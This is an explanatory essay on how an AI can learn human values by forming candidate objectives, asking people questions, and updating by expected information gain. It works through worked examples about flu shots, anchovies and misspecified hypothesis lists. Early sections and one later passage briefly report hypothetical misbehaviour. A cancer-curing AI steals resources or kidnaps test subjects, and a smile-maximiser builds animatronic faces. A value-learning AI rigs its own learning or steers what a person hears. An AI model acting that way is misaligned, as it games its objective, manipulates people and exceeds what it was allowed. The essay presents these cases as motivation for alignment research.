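# How an AI can learn human values by asking people about candidate objectives

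## Why an AI would need to ask what people want

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which the system learns what people want instead of receiving a fixed goal from its programmers. The system usually learns a reward function, which is a rule that gives each outcome or course of events a number, and then tries to make that number as large as possible. The rule is easy to write for a few tasks, such as chess, where a win counts 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. It is already hard to write for cleaning a table, and nobody knows how to write it for running a household or a hospital. So the AI has to learn the rule from people, by watching what they do or by asking them. One way of asking is to form hypotheses about what a person wants and present them to the person. A candidate objective is a hypothesis of this kind, stated so that the person can accept it, reject it or compare it with another.

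Programmers who write a goal by hand tend to leave things out, and those omissions matter when the AI is capable. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines a superintelligent machine with the goal of curing cancer. Nothing in that goal rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. Soares also discusses a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a program to recognise happy faces and voices, then build an AI that brings about as many of them as it can. Hibbard later admitted that the proposal was flawed. The easiest way for such an AI to score well is to manufacture huge numbers of animatronic figures that look happy. An AI could also understand what its programmers meant and still not act on it, just as people, Soares observes, know what sex is "for" in evolutionary terms and still use contraception.

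An AI that imitates people can at best do as well as they do. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets a higher goal, which is to learn a function that captures what people care about, so that an AI can pursue those things better than people could. To learn this function, the AI must know which parts of a person's behavior reflect what they want and which are accidents or mistakes.

An AI must also know why a person wants something. Philosophers distinguish final values, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental values, which they want because they lead to something else. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) illustrates this with an example from David Hume, in which a man exercises to stay healthy and wants health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain. The paper's own example is Miriam,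 who gets a flu shot because she doesn't want the flu. An AI that sees her at the clinic might correctly infer that she prefers to be vaccinated but wrongly conclude that she values vaccination for its own sake. It might then book her a shot she has no use for because she is already immune.

### What behaviour leaves open

The same action can fit several values, depending on what the person believes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have mistaken the can. An AI that already knows Ben hates anchovies can guess that he made a mistake, but it must have learned that he hates them some other way. If the AI does the shopping, it needs to know which explanation is right so that it can buy what Ben wants.

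The standard technique for learning from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the AI assumes that people act to get what they want and looks for a reward function that would make their actions sensible. It can work very well. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the technique and its counterpart in economics, Rawat and Rust (2026) cite a 2024 project that fitted a model of travellers' preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips and made recommendations that improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. But travellers choose routes all the time, and the things they trade off, such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, vary from trip to trip.

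Even with unlimited data of this kind, the reward function is not unique. Suppose that r(s, a) explains what a person does, where s is the situation and a the action. Take any function h that attaches a number to each situation, and define

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s′ is the next situation, E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the situations that may follow, and β, a number below 1, is the weight the person gives to the next period relative to this one. The new function adds an amount when the person arrives in a situation and subtracts the same amount when they leave it. Over a whole course of events these amounts cancel, apart from one at the start that no choice can affect, so a person with reward r′ behaves exactly like a person with reward r. The amounts cancel only while actions keep their usual consequences. When those consequences change, two reward functions that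 fitted the old behaviour equally well can predict different behaviour in the new setting, as Rawat and Rust explain.

All of this assumes that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into action, biases included. Even an AI that knew everything the person would do could not rule out any reward function, because for each one some planner produces the same behaviour. Ben might want the anchovies and choose sensibly, detest them and always pick what he likes least, or want nothing and grab cans by reflex. Preferring simple explanations would normally rule out such alternatives, but it fails here because a Ben who always picks what he likes least is about as simple to describe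 as a sensible one, and a Ben who acts by reflex may well be simpler.

People reject the perverse Ben because they share assumptions about how other people work, and Armstrong and Mindermann claim that an AI cannot get those assumptions from observation alone. Ordinary cases are more worrying. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) points out that a mistake in pursuit of one preference is hard to tell from good judgement in pursuit of another. People who are still learning a task often make such mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that watches someone improve over time. It proves guarantees for some methods and settings and shows that no guarantee is possible in others.

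Some evidence suggests that an AI could learn people's values without asking. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that the values behind people's choices in economic games can be inferred in fine detail from the choices themselves. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. But these results require a model of how people choose or a change in the circumstances in which they choose, and an AI that watches someone's ordinary life may have neither.

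Present-day language models, which learn from examples of people's choices, face the same ambiguity. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare assistant whose user keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments. Those doctors all happen to practise family medicine, so the choices don't show whether the user wants explanations or family doctors. To see which way models lean, the researchers showed nine of them up to 40 choices by a user in which a value (such as avoiding harm) always appeared with a superficial feature (such as formal language), then offered options that separated the two. The models followed the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33 percent.

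The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the number may not describe current ones. It is also not an error rate in the usual sense, because it measures what models assume when the examples cannot settle the matter. The researchers stress that the coincidence in the examples was perfect. More examples of the same kind made almost no difference, but asking the user a single question might have.

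### Outcomes that nobody has faced

Suppose the AI interprets every action correctly and knows about the tuna. It still has no record of what Ben thinks about things that have never come up. De Font-Reaulx gives the example that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it, for instance by running away from one. This is an unobserved preference, meaning that nothing in the AI's data about a person's behaviour reveals it. De Font-Reaulx calls the task of predicting such preferences from a limited sample the value generalization problem. It differs from the problem with the anchovies, where the AI had too many explanations for an action, because here there is no action to explain.

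People care about burgers, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and whether Liverpool score, and they don't seem to value these things in proportion to the pleasure they give. If they did, an AI could work out the rest of their values from a few cases. Statistics help in some domains. Spotify can predict whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band because it has data on many other listeners. But many of the situations that matter to a person are too particular for other people's habits to be a reliable guide, and for a new technology or an unprecedented catastrophe there are no earlier cases at all. De Font-Reaulx is still optimistic, because he thinks an AI can infer many of a person's values from the values it already knows.

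The gap widens as the AI becomes able to affect more outcomes. A program that picks the next song needs to be right about songs, and its ignorance about scorpions does no harm because it has no influence over them. An AI that manages a building does have influence over scorpions, so its ignorance about them could do harm. An AI with powers beyond those of any human would also have to be right about far-fetched disasters, for which statistical evidence is scarcest. Soares raises a further worry, that a system optimizing hard for the things its goal mentions will often drive the things it omits to extremes. The AI may therefore violate an unobserved preference, rather than just fail to serve it, while pursuing the preferences it knows about.

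### Asking as a procedure

Soares proposed early on that the system should identify which features of an outcome its data leave open and ask its operators about them. He also saw that this could fail if the system asked about unimportant features first. In his example, it spends the first week asking about wind patterns and the second asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the programmers have lost interest.

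One can set out the procedure as a loop.

1. Form candidates. From what it has seen, the AI draws up several candidate objectives and gives each a probability, its prior.
2. Choose a question. It picks a query, meaning one question together with its possible answers, that should tell the candidates apart.
3. Ask the person.
4. Update. It raises the probability of the candidates that made the answer likely and lowers that of the others. The result is the posterior.
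5. Act on what is still uncertain. It takes the remaining doubt into account in choosing what to do, and goes back to the first or second step when the doubt is too great.

In the example of the patient and the doctors, suppose the AI gives "wants thorough explanations" and "wants a family doctor" a probability of one half each. It asks whether the explanations are what matters. To use the reply, it needs an answer model, which is an assumption about how likely each answer is if a given candidate is true. Suppose a patient who wants explanations would say yes 90 percent of the time, and one who wants a family doctor would say yes 30 percent of the time, since most people like explanations enough to agree. After a yes, the probability of the first candidate is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent. Because the AI is still uncertain, it can recommend a family doctor who explains things well,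 which suits both candidates, and ask again before it steers the patient away from a specialist.

An AI more often asks a person to choose between two outcomes or two courses of action than to answer a question about the objective itself. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat demonstrations, comparisons and verbal instructions as choices from a set of options, and ask which reward functions each choice rules out. In their example, a robot that has to cross a room shows a person two routes, and the person picks the one that avoids a rug. That rules out every reward function on which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the destination, because both routes end there. A demonstration rules out more, since the person has in effect preferred one route to all the others, including those that never reach the destination. But the robot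 has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess invalidates the inference.

Watching people can teach an AI a lot about the situations they actually meet. Comparisons can cover other situations too, because the AI can describe an empty bedroom and one with a scorpion in it, and ask which someone prefers. The answer shows their preference but not the reason for it. They may prefer the empty bedroom out of fear, for the sake of their health, or because a child sleeps there. The AI can ask about the reason directly, with a question such as "Is it your health you care about?" A truthful yes helps the AI infer what the person wants not only about scorpions but also about gas leaks and flu shots. Asking in words can also take much less effort than demonstrating. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of a person who wants coffee every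 morning at eight, who can say so in one sentence or make coffee at eight for several days while the AI watches.

The disadvantage of asking is that the AI then depends on what people can report. It needs access to them, and people judge options differently from a description than from experience. They may also be wrong about their own objectives. In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant proposes that the AI first learn how a person wants their life to go and build on that. A reply points out that this assumes people are right about how they want their lives to go. For example, they may say they want freedom from manipulation, but they might have done better to let the AI argue with them. The proposer concedes that they are almost certainly wrong about how their own life should go.

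Asking people what they want raises two problems more fundamental than unreliable reports. First, asking can change the answer. A person's goals may depend on which persuasive moral arguments they hear, and an AI that asks questions also decides what the person hears. Second, Armstrong (2015) argues in *Motivated Value Selection* that learning values differs from learning facts because the AI already has values when it starts to learn new ones, so it may prefer a particular answer and rig the process to get it.

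The other difficulty is that some objectives have no observable definition. Hibbard's AI could detect smiles, but people wanted happiness. Health is also what statisticians call a latent variable, a quantity that people infer from observations but never observe directly. A patient can sincerely answer that health is what they care about. The AI can then measure their blood pressure, mobility and reported pain, but it still has to find out what the patient meant by "health".

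## Where the candidate objectives come from

Before an AI can ask Miriam whether she got her flu shot for her health, it needs health on its list of candidate objectives. It can infer candidates from values it already knows, look for several rules that fit the same data, or have a language model write them. The person could also write the list, but people forget roughly half of the objectives that they later recognise as their own.

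### From one value to another

De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, although he has never met the man. He assumes that the cousin values his health and an intact body, and a scorpion threatens both. He proposes that an AI make inferences of this kind with a formula:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here V(o) is what an outcome o is worth to a person in total, and r(o) is its intrinsic value, meaning what it is worth for its own sake. The outcomes x₁ to xₙ are others that o makes more or less likely. Impact is the difference that o makes to the person's prospects regarding one of them:

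Impact(o, x) = [V(x) · P(x | o) + V(not x) · P(not x | o)] − [V(x) · P(x | not o) + V(not x) · P(not x | not o)]

P(x | o) is the probability the person assigns to x happening if o does. The left bracket is therefore what the person can expect with o, and the right bracket is what they can expect without it.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes her risk is 4 percent with a vaccine and 10 percent without. Her expected value is −10 × 0.04 = −0.4 with the vaccine and −10 × 0.10 = −1 without it, so vaccination is worth the difference, 0.6, even though she doesn't value it for its own sake. If she is already immune, her risk is zero either way, so the formula gives the shot a value of zero and an AI using the formula would not book it. The usual calculation in reinforcement learning instead adds up the value of whatever is likely to follow from a situation.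 If the vaccine protected completely, that calculation would give "vaccinated" the same value whether or not Miriam was immune beforehand, because her risk afterwards would be zero in both cases.

The probabilities have to describe what o would cause. If people who catch the flu easily tend to get vaccinated, learning that someone has had the shot may raise one's estimate of their risk, even though the shot lowers it. De Font-Reaulx avoids this mistake by treating o as an outside intervention, so the AI infers nothing about what caused o. An AI would also have to choose the outcomes on its list carefully. If the list contains both the flu and the week of work Miriam would lose to it, the AI counts the lost week twice, because the value of the flu already includes it.

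The formula uses the person's own beliefs, including the mistaken ones. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses the smoker's beliefs and a negative value if it uses the medical facts instead. The AI then has two candidates, a person who wants to smoke and a person who wants to be healthy and would stop if they knew the risks. De Font-Reaulx leaves open which of the two it should serve.

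To produce candidates from behaviour, the AI runs the formula backwards. It sees Miriam at the clinic, infers that vaccination is worth something to her, and looks for outcomes that would make it so. With suitable numbers, several objectives explain the same shot equally well:

| Candidate objective | What the shot changes, in Miriam's opinion | Value of the shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid illness | Her risk of flu (worth −10) falls from 10% to 4% | 0.6 |
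| Protect her father | His risk of flu (worth −30 to her) falls from 5% to 3% | 0.6 |
| Obey her employer | Her risk of a reprimand (worth −2) falls from 30% to 0 | 0.6 |
| Be vaccinated for its own sake | Nothing else | 0.6 |

Each of these candidate objectives would give Miriam a reason to go to the clinic, but they differ in much else. If she wants to protect her father, she will want him vaccinated too, whereas if she wants to satisfy her employer, a certificate without a shot would suit her just as well.

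The AI can only list explanations that its knowledge of the world allows, so if it has never heard of employers who require flu shots, it won't list that explanation. The formula also doesn't help the AI predict r(o), the value that something has for its own sake. The AI can predict that people will dislike scorpions, because nearly everyone wants to be healthy, but it can't predict that someone wants the tiger to survive for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx proposed the formula without experiments and knew of no version of inverse reinforcement learning that represents values as this kind of hierarchy.

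### Rival rules for the same data

An AI can also find candidates without any theory of why people want things, by looking for different rules that fit the same examples. In an old machine learning story, a neural network was trained to detect tanks in photographs of a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise the weather instead. The story may be a fable, but similar things do happen. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, reports an example from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a program to identify bugs on microscope slides. The laboratory had prepared the slides for each type of bug on a different day, and the size of the air bubbles in the slides varied from day to day, so the program could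 identify the bugs with remarkable accuracy from the bubbles.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, uses the tank story in Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* to distinguish identifying ambiguities from ordinary learning. A person looking through the photographs would notice that the labels could refer to tanks, sunshine or bright pictures, and could ask which one the user meant. A program that already classifies by brightness might instead show the user random patterns of pixels at medium brightness, to find out exactly where the boundary lies. The user sees no tank and truthfully says no each time, so the program concludes that a tank has to be very bright and continues to refine the wrong idea.

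The program therefore needs to look for a second idea before it refines the first. Yudkowsky suggests blocking the concept it has learned and checking whether it can learn a different one from the same photographs. He also suggests having it generate examples of its concept and compare them with the photographs. If it can easily tell random bright pictures from the photographs of tanks, the photographs have something in common that its concept leaves out.

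In a comment on Arbital, a reader objects that a moderately sophisticated AI could predict what a person would say about a tank under clouds, so the difficulty is getting it to ask, not getting it to notice the ambiguity. Someone points out in reply that such predictions can't help with the most basic concepts, because an AI that is still learning what a user is, or what it means for a user to want something, can't yet rely on its understanding of users.

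Taylor and colleagues describe methods that keep every hypothesis that fits the data. One of them, KWIK (short for "knows what it knows"), gives an answer only when all the remaining hypotheses lead to the same one, and otherwise queries a person. At the time, efficient versions existed only for simple cases, such as a small finite set of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. A neural network can represent far too many hypotheses to keep them all, so the AI needs a short list of hypotheses that differ in ways that matter.

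In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network to produce a list of candidate objectives. In their example, the training pictures always show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify every picture correctly. An ordinary network learns whichever feature is easiest. Training several networks separately doesn't reliably produce both rules, because the networks all tend to learn the same easy feature.

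The method uses one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training does two things at once:

1. On the labelled pictures, every head learns to give the right answer.
2. On a further set of pictures without labels, which includes cows on sand and camels on grass, the heads learn to make predictions that are statistically independent of each other.

Lee and colleagues minimise the mutual information between the heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because one head could learn to give the opposite of another head's answer, and both would then be using the same feature. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, a head that uses the animal and a head that uses the background agree half the time. Neither answer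 helps predict the other, so their mutual information is 0 bits. Two heads that always contradict each other have a mutual information of 1 bit, the same as two that always agree. An optional extra term stops a head from giving the same answer to every unlabelled picture.

Then a person labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the program keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In the example, one labeled picture of a cow in the desert is enough to choose a head.

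Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. They measured accuracy on the group that each program classified worst, such as waterbirds on land. Their method reached 82.4 percent, while a pair of separately trained networks reached 34.8 percent. Using people's labels to choose between the two separate networks raised that figure only to 36.0 percent, because neither network had learned the right rule. With diverse heads, 4 labels gave better results than 128 labels did with two methods that retrain a network on the new examples.

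The method did much worse on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where it reached 55 percent on the worst group. A rival method reached 81.1 percent when its developers could adjust it using labels for the misleading feature, and 40.6 percent when they couldn't.

The same problem arises with the patient who keeps choosing family doctors who explain things, although these experiments did not involve learning preferences. One head could learn "explains treatments" and another "practises family medicine". To separate them, the AI needs descriptions of doctors who have only one of these features, such as a curt family doctor or a surgeon who explains treatments. The patient need not have said anything about these doctors, so an ordinary directory might be enough, but no such directory exists for outcomes that nobody has faced.

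Later work has made limited progress. *Diversify and Disambiguate* includes a test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck, so a program can rely on the digit and ignore the vehicle. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) presents a method that passes this test without the assumptions about the task that earlier methods needed. The method was ineffective on harder tasks. According to the paper, there is still no way to isolate the parts of the data that would lead to a different rule. Concentrating on difficult examples produced either the same rules as separately trained networks or rules based on new coincidences.

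Another problem is that when a coincidence in a person's choices is strong but imperfect, the AI may not get two clear rival rules to ask the person about. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) describes groups of three models trained on handwritten digits with a misleading shortcut. When the shortcut always predicted the label, the models became fully confident and disagreed about virtually every test image. This disagreement appeared only with strong shortcuts. In another case with a shortcut, the models' uncertainty was as diffuse as with no shortcut. Most coincidences in a person's choices are probably imperfect, though the exceptions do give the AI some evidence about which rule is right.

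Disagreement between heads can also mark an input as unfamiliar. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), a remote sensing paper, the heads learn to agree on clean images and disagree on blurred ones. An AI could use a signal like that to decide when to ask people a question, but it would need another way to decide what to ask about.

A person could not interpret even a perfect pair of heads directly, because each head is a set of numbers inside a network. Lee and colleagues use heat maps to show which part of the picture each head relies on. A person who sees that one head relies on the digit and the other on the vehicle can choose between them. An objective such as protecting one's father has no location in a picture, so someone has to put it into words.

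### Candidates written by language models

A language model can write candidate objectives that a person can read and answer. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, a 2025 study, Simon and Siebert examined the quality of such objectives. They chose six published papers in which decision analysts, who help organisations structure difficult choices, had worked out objectives for topics such as evacuating large buildings, cybersecurity and automated driving. They had GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, produce objectives for the same six topics, once from a simple request and once from detailed instructions. They rated each list from 1 to 7 on nine qualities, and at least one author of each original paper reviewed the ratings.

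The lists were easy to understand (median rating 6.25) but incomplete (median 2.75). Each list for evacuating buildings contained 20 objectives, but none concerned the risk to responders or the effect on friends and relatives. The model also mixed instrumental values with final ones. For automated driving, the model listed minimising response time, which matters only because slow responses cause accidents. The detailed instructions ruled out such objectives, but they improved only 15 of the 54 ratings, mostly by half a point, and lowered 6.

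An AI that asks people about their objectives can tolerate some of these faults. If it lists the same objective twice, it only wastes a question. Listing an instrumental value is worse, because accepting it doesn't reveal what the person wants it for. Miriam, for example, would not reveal her reason by agreeing that she wanted the vaccine. The AI could use de Font-Reaulx's formula to look for the final values behind an instrumental one, or ask the person why it matters.

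Omissions are harder to repair. The model came close to a complete list in only one of the six cases, energy decisions at the US Department of Defense. Simon and Siebert suggest that this may be because the original objectives came from public documents that the model could have been trained on. If so, language models do best with objectives that somebody has already written down, and nobody has written down an individual's unobserved preferences. The study doesn't test how well models list an individual's objectives, because it covers only organisations and public policy. Tastes differ so much between individuals that there is no expert list of personal objectives to compare a model's list with.

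Simon and Siebert report that their main findings also hold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-2. All of these models are now well out of date, and current ones may write better lists. Ralph Keeney, the decision analyst who wrote the paper on evacuation, told the researchers that both lists for his case were already "better than most individuals could create", although he would not use either for a serious analysis.

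A language model can also propose principles that would explain a record of someone's choices, given as pairs of options with the chosen one marked. The AI then keeps the principles that predict choices the model hasn't seen. For the patient, "prefers doctors who explain treatments" and "prefers family doctors" would both pass this test, and the AI should keep both. Asking for only the best principle would be a mistake, because the models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested usually favoured the superficial feature.

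### What people leave out

An AI could instead ask people to list their own objectives. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can do this for decisions that matter to them. Business students wrote down every relevant objective they could think of for a decision, such as choosing an MBA programme. They then ticked the objectives that applied to them on a list of about 30. Finally, they matched their own list to the ticked objectives, which showed how many of those they had thought of unaided.

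| | MBA students choosing a school | Executive MBA students choosing a school | MBA students choosing an internship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants with usable answers | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant (average) | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Thought of unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The students choosing a school had already made that choice in real life but still missed more than half of their objectives. Those choosing an internship were interviewing for one at the time. They did no better, even though they had a week to think, a reminder halfway through, and encouragement to consult other people.

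People forgot objectives that were important to them. The executives ranked their objectives a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 percent had not written down the one they ranked first. The students choosing internships rated the importance of the forgotten objectives at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those they had written down.

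Bond and colleagues found the same pattern outside the classroom. In 1995 Keeney began interviewing 12 executives of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He spent about an hour with each, asking what the company should achieve. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, which the group agreed represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent.

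The students do not seem to have been lazy when writing their objectives or too generous when ticking others on the list. Bond and colleagues found no sign that those who wrote least recognised most on the list, as you would expect if they had been lazy. The participants were also anonymous, so they had little reason to tick objectives just to look thorough, and even less to rate them as important later. They left about half of the list unticked. When the researchers added an objective that no one had mentioned or ticked, mentoring other employees, the students choosing internships rated its importance at only 2.9 out of 9.

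These results support showing people candidate objectives instead of relying on an open question, but they don't prove that people already had every objective they ticked. A student who reads "allows me to meet interesting people" may remember that she wants this, or may start wanting it because it sounds reasonable, and her tick looks the same either way. A low rating for one implausible item doesn't rule out that plausible items gave people new objectives.

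*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) provides better evidence that people really do forget objectives, because it gave some students hints but no answers. The researchers first reanalysed the earlier data and found that people tend to stay within one kind of objective. In the study of MBA students choosing a school, participants named 2.6 objectives in their strongest category and 0.6 in their weakest, where chance would predict 1.8 and 1.4. The researchers then gave some of a new group of students headings to write under, such as "personal costs" and "professional benefits". These students listed 12.7 objectives on average, compared with 9.2 for students with a blank page. Students who saw four sample objectives listed about 10.5 after an adjustment for the samples, which was not reliably more than with a blank page.

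The headings named no objectives, so the students had to supply the additional ones themselves. In a smaller experiment, doctoral students choosing a dissertation topic rated the objectives they added under headings almost as highly as their original ones. A heading can still prompt someone to invent an objective on the spot, but it suggests less to them than a finished candidate does. In the larger experiment, students later ticked about the same number of objectives on the full list, whichever help they had received. That suggests the hints did not change what people considered relevant. The comparison did not test the influence of the full list, because everyone saw the same one.

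An AI has reason to use both methods. With help from former students, the researchers listed 28 objectives for choosing an MBA programme, but participants still wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the list. If the AI shows people only its own candidates, it may leave out the true objective, and it can't learn that objective from their choices among the others. According to MCI's *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, Simon and Siebert recommend that people write their own list before the AI generates one, and that the two then be merged. Miriam would say in her own words why she got the shot before seeing "to protect a relative" on a list.

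## Choosing the next question

People will answer only so many questions, so an AI with a long list of candidate objectives has to choose which questions to ask. The usual method is to estimate each question's expected information gain, which is how much the answer would reduce the AI's uncertainty about the objective, averaged over all the answers the person might give. The AI then asks the question with the highest estimate.

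### Expected information gain

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely possibilities have 2 bits, and a certainty has none. The expected information gain of a question is

Gain = H(answer) − [P(c₁) · H(answer | c₁) + P(c₂) · H(answer | c₂) + …]

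H(answer) is the AI's uncertainty about what the person will say. The bracketed term is the average uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the AI knew which candidate c was the true objective. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) shows that the difference between the two equals the average amount by which the answer reduces the AI's uncertainty about the objective. The formula above is often easier to calculate than that reduction is directly, because a question may have two possible answers while the AI may have a million candidates.

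The subtraction matters because the AI may learn nothing about what a person wants from an answer it can't predict. Suppose it asks which of two identical apples the person would like. The AI can't predict the answer, so H(answer) is 1 bit. But it couldn't predict the answer even if it knew everything the person wanted, so the bracketed term is also 1 bit and the gain is zero.

Suppose an AI knows nothing about people and is considering four candidate objectives: cancer is good, cancer is bad, healthy life-years are good, and healthy life-years are bad. It gives each a probability of 25 percent and assumes people give the answer their objective implies 90 percent of the time. It asks, "Is removing a tumour good?" Two candidates imply a yes and two imply a no, so the AI's uncertainty about the answer, H(answer), is 1 bit. Even if the AI knew the objective, the 10 percent chance of a wrong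 answer would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The expected information gain is therefore about 0.53 bits.

The person says yes. The AI then asks, "Is killing everyone good?" Killing everyone would end cancer, so "cancer is bad" implies a yes, while "healthy life-years are good" implies a no. The person says no.

| Candidate | Tumour question | Killing question | Prior | After "yes" | After "no" |
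| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer is good | No | No | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| Cancer is bad | Yes | Yes | 25% | 45% | 9% |
| Healthy life-years are good | Yes | No | 25% | 45% | 81% |
| Healthy life-years are bad | No | Yes | 25% | 5% | 1% |

The two answers reduce the AI's uncertainty from 2 bits to 0.94. If the AI had asked about another tumour instead of about killing everyone, it could have expected to gain only 0.21 bits, because it already thought the answer would probably be yes.

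When people always answer correctly, the best yes-or-no question divides equally likely candidates in half, and twenty such questions are enough to pick one candidate out of a million. Some lists can't be divided like this. Suppose the AI is considering "healthy life-years are good" and a thousand variants that each make an exception for one city. If the plain version is true, a question about Lyon eliminates only the variant about Lyon. The AI can give such odd candidates a low prior because they take longer to describe, but it then relies on that prior for any city it doesn't have time to ask about. Guarantees about how many questions an AI needs usually depend on assumptions that rule out hard cases. According to Taylor and colleagues, these guarantees typically require either a very simple set of hypotheses or future cases that resemble the ones the AI trained on.

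The best question also depends on what the AI has already ruled out. Asking an ordinary person whether killing everyone is good is useful here only because the AI still considers absurd candidates plausible. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* gives the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about anyone's preferences. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how the person deciding weighs public health against individual freedom. The paper proves that decisions with an obvious right answer can't reveal this trade-off, however many of them the AI observes. An AI that has ruled out the absurd candidates should therefore ask about difficult cases. People answer these less consistently, but the bracket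 in the formula accounts for this if the AI's model of their answers is accurate.

### When the true objective is not on the list

Suppose the person in the cancer example wants people to live as they choose. This objective isn't among the AI's candidates, but it implies the same two answers, since most patients want their tumours removed and hardly anyone wants to be killed. The AI still becomes 81 percent confident that the person wants healthy life-years. If it asks one more question of each kind and gets the same answers, its confidence rises to 98 percent. It might then ban dangerous sports, even though the person wants people to be free to choose them.

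A question such as "Would it be good to stop people climbing mountains?" would expose the mistake, but the AI has little reason to ask it. Suppose people who care only about cancer would be equally likely to say yes or no. After the first two answers, the AI calculates that the climbing question would give it 0.12 bits of information and another question about tumours would give it 0.21. It bases both figures on its own list, so they leave out the value of finding out that the list is incomplete.

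The AI would also misinterpret the answer. If the person says no to the climbing question, the probability of "healthy life-years are good" falls to 45 percent, and the probability of "cancer is good" rises from 9 to 25 percent. The person has said nothing in favour of cancer, but the probabilities have to add up to 100 percent, and the AI has only four candidates to divide them among.

Robots have made this kind of mistake with physical corrections. In an example from *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther from her. The robot considers its distance from the table but not its distance from people. Because the push also changes its distance from the table, the robot concludes that she wants it to move closer to the table.

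One remedy is to add "none of these" as a fifth candidate. The AI has to decide how likely each answer would be if none of its other candidates were true, and the simplest assumption is that yes and no are equally likely. If all five candidates start at 20 percent, after the questions about the tumour and killing everyone, "healthy life-years are good" is at 65 percent and "none of these" is still at 20. If the person then says no to the climbing question, "none of these" becomes the most likely candidate at 41 percent, and "healthy life-years are good" falls to 27. This gives the AI a reason to look for new candidates or ask the person to suggest some.

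This only helps if some answer contradicts the wrong candidate. Each answer that fits "healthy life-years are good" multiplies its odds relative to "none of these" by 1.8. After ten such answers, the wrong candidate is more than 350 times as likely as "none of these". An AI that keeps asking about tumours can therefore rule out "none of these" without having tested it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, proposed having the robot estimate how well any of its candidates explains what a person does. Their answer model is

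P(action | c, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the action under c)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The number β describes how closely people follow their objective. If β is 0, people act at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. Researchers normally fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot infer it together with the objective. If a person's action would be a poor choice under every candidate, the robot infers a low β and learns less from the action. The low β is also a sign that the robot's list of candidates is missing something. In one of their examples, a person tries to keep a robot's cups close to the table, but none of the robot's candidates includes that distance. The robot should then infer a low β instead of concluding that the person wants something else.

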